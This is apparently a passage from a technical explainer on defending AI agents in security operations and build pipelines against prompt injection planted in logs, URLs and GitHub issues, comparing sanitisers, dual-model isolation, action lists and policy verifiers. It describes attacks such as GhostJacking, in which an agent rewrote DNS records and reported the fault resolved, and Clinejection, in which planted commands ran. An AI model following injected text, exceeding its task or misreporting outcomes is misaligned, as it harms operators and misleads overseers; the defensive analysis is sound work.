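
Attacker-written text often misled the agents even when it was garbled. In one application, the attacker could write only into web addresses, where URL encoding distorted the message by replacing spaces and other characters with codes. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

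The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding details of their own. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text had not mentioned, and included it in the explanation. An engineer approving the repair would have seen a false conclusion supported by correct, non-public details.

### Replacing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, uses the fixed structure of telemetry. A program usually builds each kind of log message by filling a few values, such as a time and a username, into a template. Software that has the template can therefore find the outsider's text by its position, without evaluating its content.

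Before deploying the agent, the defender runs the attack tool against their own application, using a unique marker string instead of the planted text. AIOpsShield then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find where an outsider can write text.

For each affected log message, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that matches the message and picks out its variable parts, and names each part, for example "username". The model works from five versions of the message with different random strings, because an attacker's text may contain characters that the marker did not. Ordinary code checks the regular expression and sends it back to the model if it fails to match. Strictly structured data, such as JSON, needs no regular expression because code can derive the template directly. Outsiders cannot influence this process because the setup data contains no text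 from them.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted values. A User-Agent string might become the label "UserAgent-42". The same string always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that one unusual client sent 300 requests. The original record stays in storage for people to inspect.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates, and with these in place, none of the attacks succeeded. However, the attacks came from the same tool that had located the writable fields during setup, so they were unlikely to use a field that the setup had missed. A stronger test would give an attacker time to look for such a field. Replacement should work against instructions split over several entries, since it removes every fragment in a known field, but Pasquini and colleagues did not test this.

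A record that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged, so in this respect AIOpsShield fails open. This can happen if the setup missed a page, a message has no regular structure, or a software update changes its wording. The regular expressions may also contain mistakes, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that parsing errors affect every later step, and that an agent evaluated on cleanly parsed logs may have more autonomy than it can handle once templates change.

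AIOpsShield also can't stop attacker-written text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool or another poisoned data source. This limitation matters more in a SOC, which collects records from many products. An intruder who already controls one machine can choose the filenames and command lines that appear in those records, and a test of the public website would not reveal those fields.

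A stricter design passes on only what a parser has recognised. *NLLog* (2026) describes software that sits between the SIEM and first-line triage, turns each log template into a fixed English sentence, and masks the values that vary most. It is meant to make logs easier to understand, but the masking would also remove most text planted by an attacker. Records that the parser doesn't recognise should go to a person, for the same reason that blocked alerts should.

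### When the removed text is the evidence

To test whether the AIOpsShield sanitiser makes an agent less effective, Pasquini and colleagues ran one agent on 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attacker present. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitiser and 17 of 36 with it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent failed five of the tasks in every run without the sanitiser, so the sanitiser could not lower its score on them. All 12 tasks involved either a misconfigured network port or an unregistered database user. Text from website visitors would hardly help to diagnose either fault, so removing it was bound to have little effect.

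An attack investigation is different because the attacker's text is often the main evidence. Suppose the exploit in the web-server example is in the User-Agent field. A model that receives only "UserAgent-42" cannot distinguish an attempt to run commands from an unusual browser. Its input still includes which SIEM rule fired, how the server replied, and the unfamiliar outgoing connection that followed. That may be enough to propose isolating the server, but not to determine which flaw the attacker targeted or what the command would have done.

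*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) lists removing suspected attacker text as an optional extra control, but notes that an analyst would typically need to reason about the same text. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work in SOCs but leave that to future research, so their results don't show what drawbacks the sanitiser would have there.

Code can recover some of the lost information by computing facts about the hidden text, such as its length, whether it contains shell commands or Base64, and which known exploit it matches. These facts use a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot insert a false explanation into them. But they cover only features that somebody thought to look for, and a main reason to use a language model is to handle attacks that the rule writers did not foresee.

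### One model to read, another to plan

If a model must read the attacker's text, it can be one with no power to act. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

In one design, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted value, such as yes or no. If a SOC used this design for a batch of alerts, planted text in one alert could distort the answer about that alert, but not the answers about the others.

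The dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts a value, such as a network address, ordinary code can store it in a variable. The privileged model handles only the variable's name, and the code inserts the value when a tool runs.

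*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this further with CaMeL, a system in which the planner writes a complete program before any model reads outside data, and an interpreter then runs it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that CaMeL also labels each value with its source, so the interpreter can keep untrusted values out of sensitive operations.

In the web-server example, the program might fetch the log record and ask the quarantined model whether the request tries to run a command. It would then look up the server's outgoing connections and propose isolating the server if the model answered yes and there was a new connection. Text in the User-Agent field could not make the program disable a domain controller, because the program contains no such step.

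The quarantined model's answer can still cause harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, confirms that planted text cannot add a tool call to a dual-LLM agent. But it gives an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into an email reply, which the plan then sends. Labels on the data can block this leak, but they can miss one in which the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Labels that follow only data don't attach to either number, because neither came from the private notes, but the recipient still learns something about the notes.

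Designers can also restrict what the model that reads untrusted text can return. In *AgentSys* (2026), an isolated worker must return a structured object whose fields and types the main agent has declared in advance. A field that accepts free text could still carry an instruction. *L3M* (2026) describes a stricter reader, which may return only one of three fixed words. Each call can then pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits from the untrusted page to the agent that acts, provided that the call's timing and failures reveal nothing else. More generally, *n* answers with *k* options each can pass at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. This limits how much an attacker can communicate but not the damage that results, because one bit is enough to close an alert when the question is whether it is malicious.

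The main drawback of isolation is reduced flexibility. Investigators normally choose the next query after seeing the last result, but a planner without access to results has to plan for them in advance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that most cannot support tasks in which the right steps depend on the data.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a planner can anticipate when agents operate a desktop computer. The planner had to write instructions for every screen that might appear. Its programs contained about 40 branches each, compared with about four on an earlier benchmark where agents used simpler tools. With one attempt per task, the isolated system solved 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. The paper's headline figure of 57% counts a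 task as solved if any of five attempts worked.

The isolated system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version that called the planner again at every step, while still hiding tool results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

SOC work may suit this design better than desktop work, at least for familiar alerts. Existing playbooks show that many responses follow predictable steps, which a planner could write in advance. An unfamiliar intrusion would be harder to plan for, since investigators don't yet know what they are looking for. Some isolated systems require a person to authorise data transfers that the plan needs. *Optimizing Agent Planning* therefore argues that researchers should measure how much autonomy an agent keeps as well as how many tasks it completes.

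### False values in permitted fields

Isolation fixes the steps a program can take, but outside data can still determine which ones it takes. Foerster and colleagues call attacks that exploit this "branch steering". In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the program's routine for dismissing such notices clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but neither defence stopped the attacks reliably.

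An attacker could do the same in the web-server example by writing in the User-Agent field that the request is part of the company's own security test. If this claim misled the quarantined model, the model would answer that the request was not malicious, and the program would close the alert. This would happen even though the planner never saw the attacker's text and the program ran as written. Canale's cover stories misled models that read the fields directly, and a quarantined model answering the same question has no obvious advantage.

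False values can also be numbers, which a sanitiser that removes free text would leave in place. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) sorts the features of network traffic by whether an attacker can control them directly, indirectly or not at all. For instance, an attacker cannot choose the bytes that a remote server sends back. Even within these limits, altered traffic misled language models that classify it, although the success rate varied considerably between datasets.

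Some evidence is harder for an attacker to fake. The attacker writes the User-Agent string, but a firewall outside the attacker's control records the server's outgoing connections. A program that closes alerts only on the firewall's evidence would ignore a cover story in the User-Agent string, and a policy engine can enforce this with a rule about where evidence came from. But the attacker still chooses when to connect. If the program checks only the few minutes after the request, an attacker who waits an hour would get the alert closed.

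## Limiting the actions an AI step can take

Once a false cover story has misled the deciding model, the damage depends on what the model's output can make other systems do. Three nested limits control this. The AI step's credentials limit what it is able to do. Within those rights, the model can choose only from a closed list of actions, and code that the model did not write carries them out. An argument check then limits the inputs each action accepts, such as which machines it may isolate.

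In the web-server example, the AI step might hold a key that lets it isolate, restart and wipe the company's machines through the software that manages them. The action list could offer only isolation, and the argument check could accept only machines that appear in the alert. But a bug in the code behind the list could expose the key's other powers, so the team should also remove those powers from the key. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs.

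Without limits on its actions, an AI step is open to the confused-deputy problem, in which an outsider gets an authorised program to misuse its rights. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* reports on a survey of AI in IT operations that recommends a "propose-commit split". The model may draft a change but cannot apply it, and the change goes ahead only if it passes a gate outside the model's control.

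The number of actions on an allowed list is a poor measure of how much an AI step can do. "Block an address" is one action, but it could apply to any of about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, including some that belong to the company. "Run a command" is also one action, and it lets the step do anything its credentials permit.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

Code can check a proposal only if it can locate each part. A typed schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. A schema for a proposed response might require an action from a fixed list, a target formatted as a network address, and a justification of at most 500 characters.

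Software can compare the finished output with the schema and reject anything that does not fit. Alternatively, constrained decoding prevents the model from producing such an output at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability *p* to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software works out the set *A* of tokens that could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

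*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *A*.

When the model reaches the action field, for example, only tokens that begin a permitted action name are left.

This rescaling can hide the fact that the model's most probable action is missing from the list. Suppose each action name is a single token, and the model assigns 90% probability to isolating the server, 8% to blocking an address and 2% to killing a process. If isolation is not on the list, the probabilities become 80% for blocking the address and 20% for killing the process. The output is valid and gives no sign of the omission. A check on unconstrained output would have found the unlisted action and could have sent the case to a person. A team that uses constrained decoding should therefore add an option such as "none of these, escalate", although it helps only if the model chooses it.

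Neither method makes the content correct. A valid network address may belong to the attacker, a customer or a domain controller. The justification field can still contain the attacker's words, which then reach an analyst or another model. The output can also be malformed if it reaches its length limit before it is complete, so the receiving code has to treat an incomplete proposal as an error.

### From intent to command

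Koutidis and colleagues put a control plane, the part of the system that prepares and sends commands, behind their input screen. The six actions open to the model, which the paper calls intents, are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a template. None of these isolates a machine, so the proposal in the web-server example would be impossible unless someone had prepared a script for it. The model would have to choose something narrower, such as blocking the address at the far end of the unfamiliar outgoing connection. That proposal would pass through the system as follows:

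1. A small program on the web server, the "thin agent", sends events to a central manager. The manager combines related events into an incident, with the machine's identity, a severity score and, where possible, the attacker's likely tactic.
2. The model receives the incident and a redacted excerpt from the log. It returns its analysis, the intent "block IP" and the address.
3. The manager checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument matches a strict pattern for network addresses.
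4. The manager selects a command template for the server's operating system and inserts the address.
5. The manager checks that the command calls a program on an approved list, then scans the argument for destructive patterns and shell metacharacters. These are characters such as the semicolon, which can end one command and start another.
6. The thin agent runs the finished command.

The model never writes command syntax, so planted text can influence only which action it picks and which argument it supplies. An address that matches the pattern cannot contain a second command. Filenames are harder to check because legitimate ones can contain spaces and semicolons. If an intruder gave a malicious file a name that the scan rejects, the quarantine would fail, and the file would stay in place until somebody dealt with the violation report.

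The list also allows custom scripts, a very broad category because a script can do whatever its author wrote. But it leaves out repairs such as installing a patch or restoring an old configuration. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that this omission biases the system towards containment and that wider repairs would need either a longer list or a person's approval.

### Forty-one proposals, none carried out

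The researchers tested the control plane with three simulated attacks. In the first, an intruder guessed passwords for SSH, a remote login service. In the second, a reverse shell on the victim's machine connected out to the attacker and waited for commands. In the third, the intruder used a valid account. The system took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposal.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposals | What the model proposed |
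|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 | Block the attacker's address, correctly each time |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 | Kill a process, with a target from the wrong field |
| Valid account | 14 | 4 | Block the attacker's address instead of disabling the account |

The model got 36 of its 41 proposals right, including one for an alert that contained planted instructions. But all 36 were for the password-guessing attack, where the correct response was to block an address that appeared in the log. The other two attacks produced 28 alerts, for which the model made only five proposals, all wrong.

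The service ran in manual-only mode, so all 41 proposals were waiting for a person's approval and no command left the manager. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the control plane contained both kinds of mistake, but the manager would also have held back a proposal with no mistakes.

The paper makes a hypothetical claim about the reverse shell, that the argument validator "would not dispatch" the kill command because its target did not match the expected form. This is plausible, but it depends on what the wrong field contained. A process ID is a number, so a rule number or port number from the same alert could have passed validation. The manager would then have tried to kill whichever process had that number.

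The four block proposals would have passed every check, because "Block IP" was on the list and the address was real and correctly formatted. Without the approval gate, the manager would have sent all four commands. They might have done some good, since the address belonged to the attacker, but the stolen account would have stayed active and the intruder could have logged in again from somewhere else. If the address had been a gateway shared by hundreds of customers, the block would have cut them all off. The researchers describe this mistake as "bounded" by the closed list, which is true only in that the model could not have done anything outside the list. By their account of the checks, the control plane would have stopped one of the five wrong proposals.

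According to the paper, the validator should also stop an attacker who tries to turn a response against a harmless machine. A pattern for network addresses cannot do this, because it matches the domain controller's address as well as the attacker's. The four mistakes make this more worrying, because an attacker can sometimes influence which address is most prominent in the log.

A stronger argument check would limit the model to targets that code had extracted from the incident. For the reverse shell, code would copy the process ID from the event that recorded the process, and the model would choose "process A" without writing a number. This would have prevented the wrong-field mistake, but not the other four mistakes, because the attacker's address would have been among the extracted targets. Protecting the domain controller requires a rule based on which machine the action targets.

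### GhostJacking

The proposals in that exercise only went into a queue. In August 2026, at DEF CON 34, the security start-up Tenet presented GhostJacking, an attack that exploits an agent that can both read attacker-written logs and change production systems. Forkast reports that the talk's title began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". A WAF (web application firewall) blocks suspicious requests to a website. Cloudflare's WAF also logs these requests word for word, so an attacker can plant text in the log by sending a request that the firewall is sure to block.

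SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an AI agent with two Cloudflare tools, one that could read data, including the firewall's log, and a general "execute" tool that could make changes. The attacker filled the User-Agent field with text resembling a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain. When a user asked the agent to review the blocked requests, it changed the records to fix the supposed fault, which let the attacker receive the company's web and email traffic. The agent then reported the problem as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

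Tenet reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. If that means ten trials, the true rate could be as low as about 56%. Even that would be far above the rate in Shah's 160 LogJack trials, where the same model never issued a planted command, though the attacks differed in their text, tools and task. Tenet also describes a test in which one AI session wrote attacks against another and used each refusal to find wording the target would accept. If Tenet refined the Cloudflare text in a similar way, a fixed benchmark would have been a poor predictor of the outcome.

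Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, but its figures are for companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. A company can use either without connecting an agent to it.

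The agent needed only read access to review blocked requests. A key that could not edit DNS records would have stopped the attack even if the model had followed all the planted instructions. Detection is harder because the agent took only actions it was authorised to take, so nothing triggered an alarm, according to Tenet's report as described in IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026). Jeff Brown of IANS comments that when the agent reading the logs can also alter live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

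Having one agent read and another act does not solve the problem if the second accepts the first's output without checking it. Tenet demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with an identifier that many websites expose, and Tenet found nearly 2,400 such identifiers. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a forged report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent then accepted the finding and ran the attacker's software. Forkast reports that the attack worked 85% of the time in controlled testing across more than 100 organisations.

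Tenet recommends, among other measures, denying agents outbound network access by default and requiring a person to approve every command. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the network restriction alone stops the attacker's download and the theft of data. It would help against the Sentry attack, where the agent had to fetch the attacker's software, but not much against the Cloudflare attack, where the harmful request went to Cloudflare, which the agent had to reach to do its job.

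### Bug reports in the build pipeline

The same combination exists in software build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, package and publish code. Some pipelines include an AI step that reads new issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public project) or pull requests (proposed code changes). The job that runs the model may hold repository credentials or run alongside jobs that do.

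By May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs had found a related weakness. It used the text of a public issue to make a user's agent leak data from private repositories that the agent could also access (BeyondMachines, *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data*, 2025). That December, Aikido Security reported the same kind of flaw in build pipelines. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman lists pipelines that use Gemini CLI, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, and counts at least five Fortune 500 companies among those affected. Google's own Gemini CLI repository was also vulnerable, and Google patched it within four days.

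The coding-tool company Cline added an AI step of this type on 21 December 2025. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude would analyse it with access to a shell, which can run arbitrary commands. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, tested it on a copy of the repository. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt.

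The AI step's credentials let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. However, GitHub let every workflow on the main branch share a cache, a store of downloaded files kept for reuse. An attacker who could run commands in the issue workflow could force the genuine files out of the cache and substitute altered ones. The nightly release job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the keys for publishing Cline's software. Those keys were meant for test releases, but the software registries accepted them for production releases too.

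Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the remaining key to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. According to an account relayed in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), about 4,000 people downloaded that version over eight hours, and the attacker had obtained the key through an issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache, but he is more cautious about how the attacker got the key and calls the issue workflow only the most obvious route.

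In the Cline case, the AI step had a shell, so it could reach everything its machine could reach, including a cache not covered by the repository key's listed permissions. Khan recommended removing the shell and the file-writing tools, leaving only file reads and the few GitHub commands the job needed. Cline went further and removed the AI triage workflows. It also stopped release jobs from using the cache and replaced its long-lived npm keys with credentials tied to a specific release job.

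### GitHub's restricted outputs

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, its system for AI steps, on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that ordinary build jobs share one trust domain, so a hijacked agent could read every key on the machine. The new design runs the agent in a separate container with no keys. Even the key for calling the language model is kept in a proxy outside the container, and a firewall restricts which internet addresses the agent can contact.

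The agent can read the repository but not change it. Any change it wants to make, such as opening an issue, goes into a buffer until the agent has finished. Code then applies three checks to the buffer:

- The type of change must be on the list for that workflow. An example in GitHub's *Security Best Practices* allows only creating an issue and adding a comment.
- The number of changes must not exceed a limit, such as three pull requests per run.
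- The content goes through filters that can remove web addresses and keys.

A separate job with narrow permissions makes the approved changes. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another scan, run before that job, that looks for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code. In Cline's case, this design would have kept the publishing keys from the agent, and the list would have limited its direct changes to a few harmless types.

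In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an attacker with no login credentials for the organisation could extract data from private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public one. The agent put the data in a public comment, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

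Posting a comment is about the most harmless change a workflow can make, but the comment can contain any text, including private data. A filter can recognise a key by its format, but private source code and internal plans have no fixed format. The agent needed only permission to read the private repositories, not to change them. Read-only access is therefore safe only if everything the agent can read is allowed to appear wherever it can write.

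GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a further GitHub control, a filter that hides items from the agent according to the author's relationship to the project and whether anyone has vetted them. The filter suits a workflow that handles only the maintainers' own requests, but one that triages bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write. For that job, it is safer to give the agent access only to the repositories it needs, as BeyondMachines recommended after the attack of May 2025. An agent that can read only the public repository has no private data to put in a comment.

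## Response policy as prompt text and as executable rules

A closed action list limits which actions an AI step can take, but not when it may take them. Restoring a compromised server from a backup can be on the list and still be a mistake, because it destroys any evidence that nobody has copied yet. An organisation's response policy sets out which steps an incident requires, in what order, and who has to approve them. The policy is usually a document for human staff. A team can paste it into the model's prompt or turn it into rules that code checks.

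Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tried both on real incidents. Their model reads an incident record and proposes a list of actions, which an analyst reviews before anything happens. It can choose from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host (a computer on the network), reset administrator passwords, block an outgoing address, and restore a host. A deterministic program called the verifier then checks the list against three kinds of rule:

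- A mandatory rule requires an action to be in the plan if the telemetry matches a pattern. SOCpilot has one, which requires isolation after a narrowly defined kind of reverse shell.
- An ordering rule requires one action to come before another. SOCpilot's requires evidence collection before restoration.
- An approval rule allows an action only if the incident record contains evidence of approval. SOCpilot has one for restoring a host and one for isolating it.

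The verifier repairs a plan that breaks a rule by inserting missing mandatory actions or missing earlier steps and removing unapproved actions. Another mode keeps unapproved actions and flags them for a person to decide on. The plan lists actions without their targets, so these rules cannot treat the web server differently from a domain controller.

### Repairing a plan to restore a host

Suppose the model proposes only "restore host", and the record contains no approval. The verifier makes three passes:

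1. The mandatory rule does not apply, because the telemetry shows no reverse shell. The plan is still "restore host".
2. The ordering rule requires evidence collection first. The verifier inserts it and logs an ordering violation. The plan is now "collect forensics, restore host".
3. The approval rule finds no approval for the restoration. The verifier removes that step and logs a second violation, which leaves "collect forensics".

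The result depends on the order of the passes. If the approval pass ran first, it would remove the restoration, the ordering rule would have nothing to act on, and the analyst would receive an empty plan.

In the web-server example, the same sequence could give the analyst a plan without the only mandatory step. If the exploit opened a reverse shell, the mandatory pass would insert isolation, and the approval pass would then remove it unless somebody had already approved it. Marking the isolation for approval instead of removing it would avoid this. The study does not show whether the problem occurs in practice, because none of its incidents matched the reverse-shell pattern.

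### The same policy text, opposite effects

Barbieri and colleagues chose 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC for variety and usable records, so the sample is not representative. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two plans per incident, one with policy text in the prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total. Both prompts listed the actions and stated which ones needed approval. The policy version added a line for each rule, with the action it covered, the repair and a short reason.

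| Model and prompt | Plans with a violation | Unapproved restorations | Unapproved isolations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no policy text | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy text | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, no policy text | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, policy text | 47% | 89 | 9 |

The policy text more than doubled Claude's violation rate, and nearly all of the increase came from proposals to restore a host. The researchers do not establish why, but the added text includes a rule about restoring hosts, which may have acted as a suggestion to restore one. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 14 plans in 200, which the researchers call a borderline effect.

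Prompt text can also work well. In LogJack, the instruction not to execute fixes worked well for most models. A team therefore has to test its own wording on its own model, and again when either changes.

The verifier changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). In three reruns, the share of changed plans stayed between 54.9% and 56.1%. Removing the actions did not lower any plan's overlap with the tasks analysts had recorded for the same incident.

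### What counted as a violation

These results look less impressive because of how the study measured violations. No incident record contained an approval for restoring a host, so every plan that proposed a restoration broke the rule. Claude's 87% violation rate is therefore little more than the share of its plans that proposed restoring a host (86.5%).

The models also could not request approval, because their answers could contain only action names. The prompt described the model as a copilot whose proposals go to an analyst, so proposing a restoration for the analyst to approve arguably follows the policy. The verifier's other mode would have replaced the 466 removals with requests for a decision. But Claude's plans with policy text would have generated 182 requests over 200 incidents, and these would help only if people reviewed them carefully.

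The analysts' own plans, which the researchers reconstructed from recorded tasks, contained no violations. This is not evidence that analysts follow the policy better than models do, because the study's method left almost no way for a violation to appear. The records never show an analyst restoring a host, so the plans could not break the restoration rules. For isolation, the study had no approval logs and inferred approval from the recorded tasks. In effect, an isolation counted as approved if an analyst had carried it out. The counts fit this reading. The records contain 191 isolations, which would leave nine incidents without one, and each set of model plans had eight or nine unapproved isolations.

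The finding about overlap has the same weakness. None of the 466 removed actions appeared in the analysts' records, so removing them could not reduce the share of recorded tasks that a plan covered. A harder test would include incidents in which an analyst restored a host with approval, because a verifier with incomplete approval data might wrongly remove that step.

The verifier also could not correct the models' most common omission. The plans left out 515 of the password resets that analysts had recorded, about two-thirds of the total. No rule required a reset, so those plans could pass every check.

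Only the two approval rules applied to the 800 plans. Barbieri and colleagues separately tried 18 candidate rules over 14 actions, and 17 of them took effect, including insertions and ordering repairs. That trial confirms the repair code works but does not measure how often models skip mandatory steps or put them in the wrong order.

The study does establish that stating a policy in the prompt is no guarantee of a compliant plan.

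### Rule languages for agents

SOCpilot checks a whole plan before an analyst reads it, whereas most rule languages for agents check each tool call just before it runs. A check at that point can use the call's actual arguments, such as the address of the server to isolate, but not the agent's later actions.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on the call's arguments. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two languages for agents on its platform. Cedar evaluates each request in isolation, while Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, can also take earlier actions into account. Microsoft and Google also have authorisation languages for their clouds, though Shi and colleagues consider the existing languages poorly suited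 to agents, whose needs change during a task.

| Language | What a rule can refer to | Who writes the rules | How conflicts resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCpilot | Action names and order, telemetry, recorded approvals | The SOC | Repairs run in a fixed order; the verifier rejects circular ordering rules |
| AgentSpec | The next action, changes in the environment, the agent's earlier steps | Users or developers; a model can draft | Every triggered rule applies; the language defines no priority |
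| Progent | The tool and arguments of the current call | A model for each task; people for permanent rules | Forbid beats allow; higher-ranking policies come first |
| Cedar | Who is asking, the action, the resource, the arguments | Security or operations teams; a model can draft | Forbid beats permit |
| Dogwood | The same, plus earlier calls in the session | The same | The same |

Progent, Cedar and Dogwood block any call that no rule allows. This default protects a team that adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it. An explicit prohibition is also worthwhile because, as AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains, it still applies if somebody later writes a permission that is too broad.

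Progent checks an organisation's permanent rules first, then applies the current task's rules to any call that the permanent ones do not cover. If the permanent rules omit domain controllers, the task rules can allow them to be isolated, so the organisation has to forbid this explicitly in its permanent rules.

AgentSpec is the most flexible of these languages. Its conditions are functions written in ordinary code, and a rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking a person, making the model reconsider, or running a prepared action. A rule can also trigger when the agent is about to finish, so it could catch an agent that was closing a reverse-shell incident without isolating the host. Engines that only allow or deny calls cannot catch this omission, because there is no call to check. But a rule is only as reliable as its condition function, and a rule that asks the model to reconsider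 still leaves the decision to the model.

### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code, then gave an agent 30 risky instructions of each kind. They report that the rules intercepted more than 90% of unsafe programs. In their counts by category, however, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules stopped 333 of them, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent did not write the flaw it was told to write. The researchers inspected the 333 stopped programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one stop in six was a false alarm.

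The rule writers had worked from descriptions of these same risks, so the test gives little evidence about risks that nobody foresaw. It also included no ordinary programs. In a separate test with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, and the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, far less than a screening model needs.

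Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The agents in both tests ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and neither benchmark includes SOC work.

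A model writes Progent's rules for each task. It drafts a policy from the user's request and may revise the policy after a tool returns new information, which could include planted text. Each revision therefore goes to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

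meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other revision needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions did.

The 1.0% figure comes from runs that approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. With the initial policy fixed, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. With manual approval they never succeeded, but that result assumes a reviewer who always refuses an attacker's address or unrestricted access to a sensitive tool.

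Two of Progent's assumptions fit a SOC poorly. The first is that a trusted user makes the initial request. In a SOC, work often starts with an alert, which may contain the attacker's text. A team would have to derive the initial policy from the type of alert and the matching playbook, without showing the model the attacker's text. The second is that removing permissions is always safe. If planted text led the model to drop isolation from the allowed calls, the solver would accept the change without human approval, and the agent could no longer contain the intruder.

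### Rules about earlier actions

Rules about order and approval depend on what has already happened. Dogwood can express them, but Cedar cannot, because it returns the same decision for the same request regardless of earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits an agent to sell shares only if somebody approved the sale of that stock, in that quantity, within the previous hour. A SOC could write a similar rule that permits restoring a host only after evidence collection on that host has finished.

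Dogwood would cover SOCpilot's ordering and approval rules, but it would block a tool call that breaks them, whereas SOCpilot repairs the plan. Dogwood cannot yet require that an action eventually happen, so it has no equivalent to SOCpilot's mandatory isolation. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists such rules among the planned features.

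These rules can check only the history of the current session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so an approval from two days earlier does not count. If the team adds or changes a temporal rule during an investigation, AWS ends the open sessions, and the next one starts with no record of approvals or collected evidence.

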